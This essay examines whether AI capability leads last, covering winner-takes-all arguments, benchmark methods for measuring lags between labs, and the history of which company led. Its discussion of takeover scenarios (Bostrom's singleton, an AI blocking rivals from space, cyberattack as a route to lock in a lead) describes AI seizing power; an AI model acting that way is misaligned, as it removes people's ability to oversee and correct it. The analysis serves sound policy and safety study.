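# How long leads in AI capability last, and what that means for winner-takes-all arguments

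## The winner-takes-all argument and the role of lead time

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the world's most capable AI systems. They are called AI labs because most of them once did only research, though they now sell their models to the public. The frontier is the highest level of capability that any AI model has reached by a given date, and a frontier model is one at or near that level. Labs test new models in-house before releasing them, so the public frontier, which counts only released models, can be below the actual frontier. Compute is the computing capacity that labs use to train, test and run their models, most of it in data centres full of specialised chips. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, such as programming problems, that yield a score.

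Several leading labs are close together by such scores. In August 2026, Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's SpaceX, scored about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Max on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) treats this result and a new Meta model from the same week as the return of two companies that had long been in AI's second tier.

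In most industries, a firm that falls a few months behind loses some customers and tries again. Lead times in AI attract more attention because many people believe that the first developer to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the valuable work people do, could keep its lead permanently and shape the whole future. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay on whether one AI or many will end up in control, argues that this belief underlies both the valuations of AI companies and the talk of a national AI race.

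### The argument in five premises

1. Some developer will be the first to build superhuman AI, well beyond the best people at nearly every kind of intellectual work.
2. That developer's lead will last, or grow.
3. The lead will become a decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world.
4. The holder can then fix how the reachable universe is to be used, and the value at stake is astronomical.
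5. So being first, or making sure that the right party is first, outweighs most other aims.

Different people have defended different parts of this, and few have defended all five.

The fourth premise is the source of the term "the lightcone", which writers on AI use as shorthand for all that the future could contain. In physics, the future light cone of an event is the region of space and time that a signal leaving the event could reach without travelling faster than light. Everything that humanity or its machines could ever settle or build lies inside the future light cone of the present.

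Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the image in a May 2019 interview, saying that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value", which he thought should not go to one group of investors. OpenAI had just capped its investors' earnings, with everything above the cap going to its nonprofit parent. Such a cap is useful mainly if one company might end up with a large part of the world's wealth. Hedley, Gandhi, Calvin and colleagues (2025) quote the remark in *Not for Private Gain*, an open letter against OpenAI's plans to restructure. They also reproduce a May 2015 email in which Altman accepted a mild version of the fifth premise. He thought humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

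By May 2025 Altman had moved away from the idea of a single winner, at least in public. In a letter to staff that OpenAI (2025) published, he wrote that the cap had made sense when "there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in "a world of many great AGI companies". The letter is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks, because OpenAI had another reason to drop the cap. *Not for Private Gain* cites reports that recent investors had made their money conditional on its removal, which would have mattered to OpenAI whether or not Altman still expected a single winner.

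*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* uses the word more literally. It argues that an AI established in some region of space would probably be very hard to dislodge. An AI could therefore take most of the lightcone without destroying its rivals, just by stopping them from launching probes. But probes may need thousands of years, possibly millions, to settle securely in a distant galaxy, and the AI would have to keep blocking its rivals for all of that time. An argument that starts from a lead of a few months needs further premises to show how the leader could do this.

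### Takeoff speed and the size of the lead

The fullest account of how they might do so is chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether a single AI project could get to dictate the future. According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the chapter, Bostrom separates having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. A project that fully used its advantage would form a singleton, his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. He thought an AI would be more likely than a group of humans to use its advantage this way.

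Whether the frontrunner gains the advantage depends on how far ahead it is and how long takeoff lasts. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human experts. Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind. If takeoff lasts a week, it is over long before the rival has started. If takeoff lasts ten years, the rival goes through it alongside the leader for nine and a half of them, and the six-month lead may never matter much. Bostrom adds that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project that starts just behind can still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence, even though their takeoffs overlap. The gap also depends on other factors, such as how quickly ideas spread and whether governments regulate or seize the winnings.

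Bostrom's argument depends mainly on the speed of the takeoff and does not assume a long lead. In the historical technology races he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. In the preceding chapter, he treats the rate of improvement as the effort and skill going into the system (optimization power) divided by the difficulty of improving it (recalcitrance). *Superintelligence 6*, the companion summary, explains that he expects optimization power to grow once AI reaches human level, because success attracts money and people. He expects it to grow faster still after what he calls the crossover, the point at which much of the improvement comes from the AI's own work. He also expects recalcitrance to fall. He concludes that a fast or medium takeoff is likely and that a slow one remains possible.

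The summary calls this one of the most controversial arguments in the book. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, dissented in Grace's discussion of the following chapter. He argued that new technologies usually spread worldwide, or at worst stay within one country or coalition in wartime. He also argued that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, and usually earns more by selling the technology than by hoarding it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

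That number is now out of date. By the same calculation, a project with a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold rise, and by 2025 OpenAI was writing about needs in the hundreds of billions. Christiano's more general point has held up better. Someone who expects AI to produce a single winner has to explain why AI should spread less than other technologies have. Bostrom's answer is that a fast takeoff would bring an abrupt jump in productivity.

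### The national version

*Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, replaces Bostrom's leading project with a country and makes the argument about American security. His analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with technology some 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's dug-in army, the fourth-largest in the world, in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, because billions of automated researchers would get through decades of military development in that time. If AI improves itself very quickly, he finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

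The comparison with the 1991 Gulf War holds only if AI speeds up AI research. Nobody has a 20-year lead in AI, so faster research would have to turn a short lead into a long one, which is Bostrom's takeoff scenario applied to military power. The coalition also left Saddam Hussein in power after its victory, so an overwhelming battlefield advantage does not guarantee control over what follows.

In Aschenbrenner's version of the fourth premise, a dictator with superintelligence could rely on perfectly obedient robot police and soldiers, which would remove the coups and revolts that have ended dictatorships in the past. He thinks the United States could lose its lead, because he expects China to build data centres and power stations faster and to steal American methods unless the labs tighten their security. He also wants a lead for the sake of safety. A country two years ahead could spend some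 months making its systems safe, for example by pausing for half a year in the middle of the takeoff, but a country two months ahead could not. So someone who rejects the idea of world domination can still care whether a lead is two months or two years.

The head of an AI company and the US president have taken similar positions. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued for limits on China's access to AI chips. He reasoned that AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*. Amodei presented this as a possibility and said it was unclear whether such a one-sided world would last. President Trump's foreword to the American AI policy of July 2025 was less guarded, calling for "unquestioned and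 unchallenged global technological dominance", as TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* reports.

A prize this large gives each side a reason to hurry, even with a system it does not trust. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes Washington and Beijing as stuck in a "suicide region", where each knows the technology is unsafe but fears the other's success more. But racing does not show that the racers have good reason to expect a permanent prize. In the economic model of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and once the market is large enough, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value.

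### What a record of lead times can test

Only the second of the five premises, that the lead lasts or grows, is directly about how long anyone stays ahead. If superhuman AI is possible, it is nearly trivial that somebody will be first. Whether a capable AI brings power over rivals is a separate question. Grace points out that an AI could out-produce the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because its many copies might work for many different owners. How much the lightcone is worth, and how much anyone should sacrifice for a chance at it, are questions for physics and ethics.

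The essayist Gwern Branwen questions whether the winner of an AI race would use its lead. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* supposes that the racers reach AGI a year or perhaps two before China, and asks what they would do next. They could hack Chinese AI programmes, try to get rival AGI banned and back the ban with air strikes, license the technology to Beijing, or enjoy a year of very fast growth while China catches up. The first two options are attempts to make the lead last, but Branwen doubts that the governments concerned would carry them out. Lead time still matters indirectly, because it determines how long the winner would have to act. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* expresses doubt that elections or the slow accumulation of wealth could make a lead last if the winner had only months, and describes cyberattack as the most likely quick route.

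People have drawn opposite conclusions about the second premise from the same short leads. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, gave his view in an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints with approval. He wrote that "Doomers" had predicted the leading model would improve itself and leave the others far behind. Instead, the top models clustered around similar scores and companies kept leapfrogging one another, which he thought should not be possible in a rapid takeoff. He counted five major American companies competing at the frontier and welcomed the result because no single body held all the power. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) likewise concluded from the post that the fear of one model dominating all the others now looked far-fetched.

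Sacks also wrote that this could change. By July 2026 a narrow gap no longer reassured him, at least when the company closing it was foreign. After the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks, he warned that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). The two statements are compatible if losing means losing markets and influence, but harder to reconcile if it means losing permanently, because leapfrogging would give the loser another chance to lead.

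The opposite conclusion is that these short leads are a poor guide to what follows, because they come from a period when people did most of the research. Grace supports this by arguing that, before the crossover, most of an AI system's improvement comes from outside the project, which suggests that rivals are improving at a similar pace. Bostrom's account therefore predicts close scores at this stage, so they cannot count against it. Similarly, a footnote in the essay on monotheism says that the rise of several closely matched labs has made a future of many AIs the more popular expectation, but that a prize for only the first to succeed should also attract many competitors and produce a close race.

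Leapfrogging shows that no lab had pulled far ahead of the others by the time Sacks wrote, but it doesn't show what would happen once AI systems do most of a lab's research. The objection that rivals will always be close behind is also much older than frontier chatbots. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already heard it several times and argued against it from historical cases. Still, people who expect a single winner need to make a prediction that could prove wrong, because otherwise their view is compatible with any number of close races. If automated research lets a leader pull away, the gaps between labs should begin to widen as AI systems take over more of the work. If the gaps stay the same as this happens, people who expect a single winner should lower their confidence.

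## How a lead is measured in months

Nobody can directly observe the gap between two labs in months, so evaluators estimate it from test scores. They combine a model's scores into one estimate of its ability, plot that estimate against the model's release date, and look up when the leader's models had the same ability. Two organisations do this regularly and publish their methods: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

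### From test scores to a scale of ability

Both rely on item response theory, which psychometricians developed to compare students who had answered different exam questions. The AI model takes the place of the student, and each benchmark task takes the place of a question. CAISI (2026) uses the simplest version, in which each model has one ability, θ, and each task has one difficulty, δ:

probability of success = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

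The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, and 88% of the time if its ability is 2 higher.

CAISI estimates the abilities (θ) and the difficulties (δ) together, by searching for the values that best reproduce a grid of results. In its May 2026 analysis, the grid covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves difficult tasks gets a high ability. CAISI gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, so that a domain with many benchmarks doesn't dominate the result.

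CAISI reports ability in points, much like chess ratings. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by ten. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1,260 points, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 Pro had 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 93%.

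The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single scale of model capability, predicts a model's whole score on a benchmark instead of its success on each task. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, or ECI, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term α is the benchmark's slope, which is how sharply it separates models with capabilities near its difficulty. For example, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model that improves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

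CAISI can do without a slope for each benchmark partly because it estimates the difficulty of every task. If a benchmark's tasks range from easy to hard, its total score rises gradually with ability anyway. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* describes test designers' choice between questions of similar difficulty, which detect small differences between models but only within a narrow range of ability, and questions of varied difficulty, which cover a wide range less precisely.

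According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the ECI draws on 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The estimates do not use release dates, so they do not assume that capability grows steadily over time. Epoch AI nevertheless finds that the frontier has risen along a nearly straight line, at about 14 points a year, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At this rate, a seven-point gap corresponds to six months.

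### Lag, forward-looking gap and catch-up time

"Six months behind" can mean several things. The lag, or backward-looking gap, is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level of capability. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level while the leader keeps advancing. The catch-up time is how long the follower would take to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

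Suppose the leader is at 160 points and gains 15 a year, while the follower is at 150 and gains 10 a year.

- The leader was at 150 eight months ago, so the lag is 8 months.
- The follower needs a year to gain ten points, so the forward-looking gap is 12 months. By then the leader will be at 175, and the lag will have grown to 12 months as well.
- If the leader stops and the follower keeps its speed, the catch-up time is also 12 months. But followers learn from the leader's new papers and products. If the follower gains only 7.5 points a year without them, the catch-up time is 16 months, twice the lag.

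The lag depends on how fast the leader moved in the past, while the forward-looking gap and the catch-up time depend on how fast the follower will move. Most published figures are lags because lags can be calculated without a forecast.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates a lag of about six months for Kimi K3 and a forward-looking gap of eleven. Part of the difference comes from the starting date. The eleven months run from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model to match. The same forecast gives a gap of less than eight months if counted from Kimi K3's release in July.

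### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. From DeepSeek's published scores, CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In CAISI's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

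*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, says that on reasoning the model trails the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* says the report places V4 level with models roughly half a year old. The two-month figure was CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's published scores, which were close to those of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6. On BrowseComp, a web research test, it reported 83.4% and 83.7%. In programming contests V4 Pro had a rating of 3,206, slightly above GPT-5.4's 3,168.

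CAISI's results were less even:

| Test | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (held-out) | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (held-out) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
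| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |

On the six tests from SWE-Bench Verified down, V4 Pro is ahead of Opus 4.6 or within five percentage points of it. It is 14 to 17 points behind on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. PortBench, which CAISI built, asks a model to rewrite a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CTF-Archive-Diamond contains 285 hacking challenges. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set are held-out benchmarks, which means their questions are not public and developers cannot train models on them. CAISI also committed to its tests before it saw any results, while DeepSeek chose which benchmarks to report.

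DeepSeek may have trained its model, deliberately or not, to do well on famous public tests. The scores are consistent with this explanation but don't establish it. V4 Pro also does badly on the hacking challenges, which are not held out. The three tests with large gaps also leave the most room for improvement, while on most of the others every model already scores high. So some of what looks like training on the test may be due to harder tests separating models better.

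The software around the model may also affect scores. CAISI ran every model in the same simple agent program, whereas DeepSeek used its own. V4 Pro's score on SWE-Bench Verified was almost seven points lower in CAISI's setup than in DeepSeek's, and Opus 4.6's was about two points lower than the figure in DeepSeek's report. CAISI's setup may therefore have lowered V4 Pro's scores on PortBench and the hacking challenges, where models also work as agents, but it would not explain the result on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A general fault in how CAISI ran the model is unlikely, since CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's figure on GPQA-Diamond.

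A different selection of tests also supports the eight-month estimate. Epoch AI gives V4 Pro an ECI of 149.2, just below GPT-5's 150. That makes eight months more credible than two, although a flaw in item response theory itself would affect both estimates.

### Trend lines, ceilings and the choice of tests

New models arrive in jumps, so a follower rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier frontier model. One way to estimate its lag is to find the nearest frontier models above and below it. On Epoch AI's figures, V4 Pro falls between GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3-pro, which scored 147.5 in June 2025, so its lag was between 8.6 and 10.5 months. Another way is to draw a straight line through the frontier models and find where it crosses the follower's score. Epoch AI's line crosses V4 Pro's score of 149.2 in mid-July 2025, which gives a lag of 9.2 months. The uncertainty in the score matters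 more than the choice of method. V4 Pro's 90% interval runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which on the same line gives a lag of between seven and a half and nearly eleven months.

CAISI also uses trend lines. According to the appendix of its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it draws one line for each country, through the models that beat every earlier model from that country, starting with OpenAI's first full reasoning model, o1. scaling01 also prefers lines, because they are less sensitive to the timing of a single release, but concedes that they hide sudden breaks in a trend. If a follower has just made a real leap, the line will overstate its lag until more models confirm it.

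Scores with a ceiling, such as an index that runs from 0 to 100, compress differences near the top. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by 1.5. Going from 95% to 98% looks like a smaller step but multiplies them by 2.6. Taking the logarithm of the odds undoes the compression. When scaling01 did this to the Artificial Analysis index before matching it to the ECI, the average error of the match fell by 37%.

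If a test is too easy to detect a difference between two models, no formula can recover that difference from the scores. In July 2026 CAISI reported scores of 95.0% for Mythos Preview and 95.7% for V4 Pro on SMT 2025, a set of advanced high school mathematics problems. Someone with only those scores would have called the models equal, but on PortBench Mythos Preview scored 80% and V4 Pro scored 44%.

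The choice of benchmarks can therefore change the measured lead. Grok 4.6 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol Max on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, but Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 156.2, compared with 161.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 90% intervals do not overlap. GPT-5.3 Codex had already reached Grok 4.6's level in February, so by ECI Grok 4.6 was six months behind the frontier. scaling01 points out that the Artificial Analysis index uses weights set by hand, with 58% on agent tasks and short coding problems, and regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general ability.

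The ECI avoids hand-set weights, but someone still has to choose its benchmarks, and it assumes that one number can describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that this assumption is false and defends it as a simplification that works. It reports that Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* responds to this problem by estimating four abilities for each model.

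A lag can differ by skill for the same reason. CAISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about level with a December 2025 model overall, but with a February 2026 model in cybersecurity. A lag in hacking or AI research may matter more to an argument about decisive strategic advantage than the average lag across all skills.

The data are also thin by the standards of human testing. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more questions than the exams the standard statistical tools were designed for, and that the models' abilities may be clustered. Some estimates also rest on very few tasks. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American institutes gave Kimi K3's overall cyber score an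 unusually wide margin of error because it came from one benchmark with 41 tasks.

### The public frontier and the internal frontier

These calculations all use the dates on which outsiders learned of models, but a lab can use a model well before then. Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. It announced the model on 7 April but gave access only to a few partners, for defence against cyberattacks. It released Fable 5, the first model of the same class for general use, on 9 June, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

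Staff began using the model in February, three and a half months before its general release in June, so a rival's measured lag can change by that much depending on which date the analyst picks. Customers care about the release date, but February is better for the argument that AI will speed up AI research, because a lab can use a model for research as soon as its staff have access. The February date is still approximate, since the version staff first used may have been weaker than the one announced in April.

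Leader and follower both finish their models some time before releasing them, so the lag measured between releases is too short only if the leader waits longer. scaling01 suggests that American labs test more thoroughly for safety than Chinese ones, and that this could make the true lag about a month longer than the measured one.

Counting the leader's unreleased model changes some measures of its lead more than others. If the follower is far below that model, the lag by the nearest-model method stays the same, because it depends on when the leader passed the follower's present level. The forward-looking gap and the catch-up time grow, because the follower has further to go. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, with a range of 158 to 166, while the best released model on 24 February had 156.2. On those figures, Anthropic's staff were using a model about five points above the public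 frontier, or roughly four months of progress at the recent rate.

The difference may now be larger. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). While the pause lasts, charts of released models will show rivals gaining on Anthropic even if its internal models are improving faster than theirs. This makes it harder to test whether gaps widen as AI takes over more of the research, because the lab with the largest internal lead could be one that has stopped releasing models.

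Outsiders with access to the internal models could correct for this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who he says get "employee-like access". Such evaluators could in principle record when internal models reach a given capability, but only at labs that give them access.

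## How long one company stays ahead of the others

OpenAI's GPT-4, released on 14 March 2023, had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for 352 days, according to Epoch AI. Seventeen other models took first place between then and June 2026. None of them kept it for 100 days, and their median time in first place was about seven weeks.

Companies lead for longer than models do, because a leading model often loses first place to a newer one from the same company, so the table below tracks companies rather than models. Each row starts with a model that put its developer ahead and ends with the first model from another closed developer (one that offers its best models only through its own service) to reach the same score. Most of the dates and scores come from Epoch AI. The GPT-6 Astra score comes from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.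 Mythos Preview has no published ECI, so its row uses hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, described in the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Advance | Date | First closed rival to match it | Date | Months | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 14 Mar 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 Feb 2024 | 11.6 | ECI: 126.2, then 126.5 |
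| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | 29 Feb 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 9 Apr 2024 | 1.3 | ECI: 126.5, then 127.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 9 Apr 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 Jun 2024 | 2.4 | ECI: 127.6, then 130.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 Jun 2024 | o1-mini (OpenAI) | 12 Sep 2024 | 2.8 | ECI: 130.0, then 136.6 |
| o1-mini, released with o1-preview (OpenAI) | 12 Sep 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 24 Feb 2025 | 5.4 | ECI: 136.6, then 141.8 |
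| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 Mar 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | 0.7 | ECI: 144.6, then 147.1 |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 Apr 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | 7.1 | ECI: 147.1, then 153.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 Nov 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | 0.8 | ECI: 153.1, then 153.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 16 Apr 2026 | 4.1 | ECI: 155.1, then 155.9 |
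| Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 7 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), which came close | 23 Apr 2026 | 0.5 | AISI hacking tests |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 Jun 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | early Sep 2026 | about 3 | ECI: 162.5, then 166 |

The median gap on the ECI is just under three months, but some rows are less certain than they look. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's score between 120.8 and 130.1, so Claude 3 Opus, which scored 0.3 points higher, at best matched it. The first rival to score clearly higher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 15 months after GPT-4. o3's seven-month lead could as easily be counted as three months, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it in July 2025.

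### Changes at the top

First place on the ECI passed from one company to another nine times between March 2023 and June 2026, and a tenth time when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The ninth change is doubtful because Claude Fable 5 moved ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro only in a later version of the index. In an earlier calculation by Epoch AI, it was just behind, with 161.0 points to 161.3. Other indices give different counts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on that index in February 2026. It never led the ECI, because OpenAI released the slightly stronger GPT-5.3 Codex on the same day.

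Companies have taken turns leading the ECI, but much less equally than Sacks's term "leapfrogging" suggests. OpenAI was in first place for 1,014 of the 1,183 days (86%) between the releases of GPT-4 and Fable 5, Anthropic for 124 and Google for 45. Whenever another company took the lead, OpenAI regained it within about three months.

One company stayed ahead for most of three years, which gives some support to the premise that a lead lasts. Leads that grew are much harder to find. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 5.8 points above the best model any rival had released, or about five months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic's Fable 5 matched it 47 days later. Anthropic probably did not make up five months of progress in those seven weeks. Its staff had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since February, so much of OpenAI's lead existed only among released models.

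The hacking tests also suggest that the two companies were close that spring. AISI gave the models tasks that would take a human expert up to 12 hours, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (fragments of text) per task. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest tasks. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. Both models had reached the top of the test's range, so it could not measure the gap between them.

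AISI also tests whether models can attack two simulated computer networks from start to finish. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten. The difference on the first network could easily be due to chance, but the results on the second suggest that Anthropic was still somewhat ahead. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts both models among the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. The two companies made these jumps within 16 days of each other.

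### Latecomers and dropouts

Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have led the ECI. In May 2023, Google's best model, PaLM 2-L, scored more than 11 points below GPT-4, and Google did not take first place until March 2025. Anthropic was out of first place from September 2024 to June 2026.

Several others came close and fell back, on Epoch AI's figures:

- Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one point below the leader in July 2024. Llama 4 Maverick, in April 2025, was almost 12 points below. Meta started again with a new series called Muse Spark, and by August 2026 its best model was about level with GPT-5.2 Pro, then eight months old.
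- The French company Mistral was 2.5 points below the leader in July 2024. Its Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scored slightly less than OpenAI's o1 had in December 2024, so it was more than 16 months behind.
- xAI was almost level with the leader when it released Grok 4 in July 2025. In April 2026 its Grok 4.3 Beta scored less than the eight-month-old GPT-5.
- Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2025, released its first models in July 2026. The better of them was level with GPT-5, by then 11 months old.

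None of these companies has left the business, and Meta's return shows a company can recover. But in over three years, only Google has gone from well behind to first place.

### The standing in late 2026

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its index. Astra led on the ECI, 166 to 164. Lee found that Astra's lead came partly from mathematics, and that Fable 5.1 was still ahead on software engineering benchmarks, 167 to 164.

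The order changed again within weeks. On 27 October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version of its index, with 60% of the weight on tests whose questions or answers are private. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was first with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. The two companies filled the top five places, and Google's best model had 50 points. Three weeks later Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had 60 points but was only third. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 was first on 17 November and GPT-6.2 Astra second.

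Which model leads in late 2026 depends on what it is used for. Fable 5.2 was ahead in factual knowledge and on difficult physics problems, while Astra was better at carrying out scientific research tasks and controlling robots. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models are at the top of the ECI. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first on another new benchmark, which has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but found it poor at software engineering.

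### How a fast follower catches up

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces a leader's advance soon after it appears, at lower cost than the original discovery. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether companies with little compute can compete, describes the ways to do this.

Once one company makes a breakthrough, its followers know that it can be done, even before they know any details. The essay compares this to the four-minute mile. Runners had tried for years to break that time, and within seven weeks of Roger Bannister doing it in 1954, a second runner did too. A lab seeking a breakthrough has to divide its people and compute among many ideas, most of which will fail. Once a rival has shown that one of them works, the lab can put far more of its effort into that one.

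Next it works out the method from whatever is public. The best-documented case involves Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins in late 2020. Outsiders knew that the system went straight from the sequences of related proteins to a structure, used attention (the mechanism by which language models relate distant words), and had a component that handled rotated structures consistently. They did not know the exact architecture, the training tricks or the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces).

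About seven months later, a small academic team published RoseTTAFold. On the contest's proteins, it scored 80.3% for similarity to the true structure, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about half as much compute to train. DeepMind published its full method the same day, so the academics had come within about ten points of AlphaFold 2 using only hints about its method. Nobody can know how long they would have taken to close the remaining gap without DeepMind's paper.

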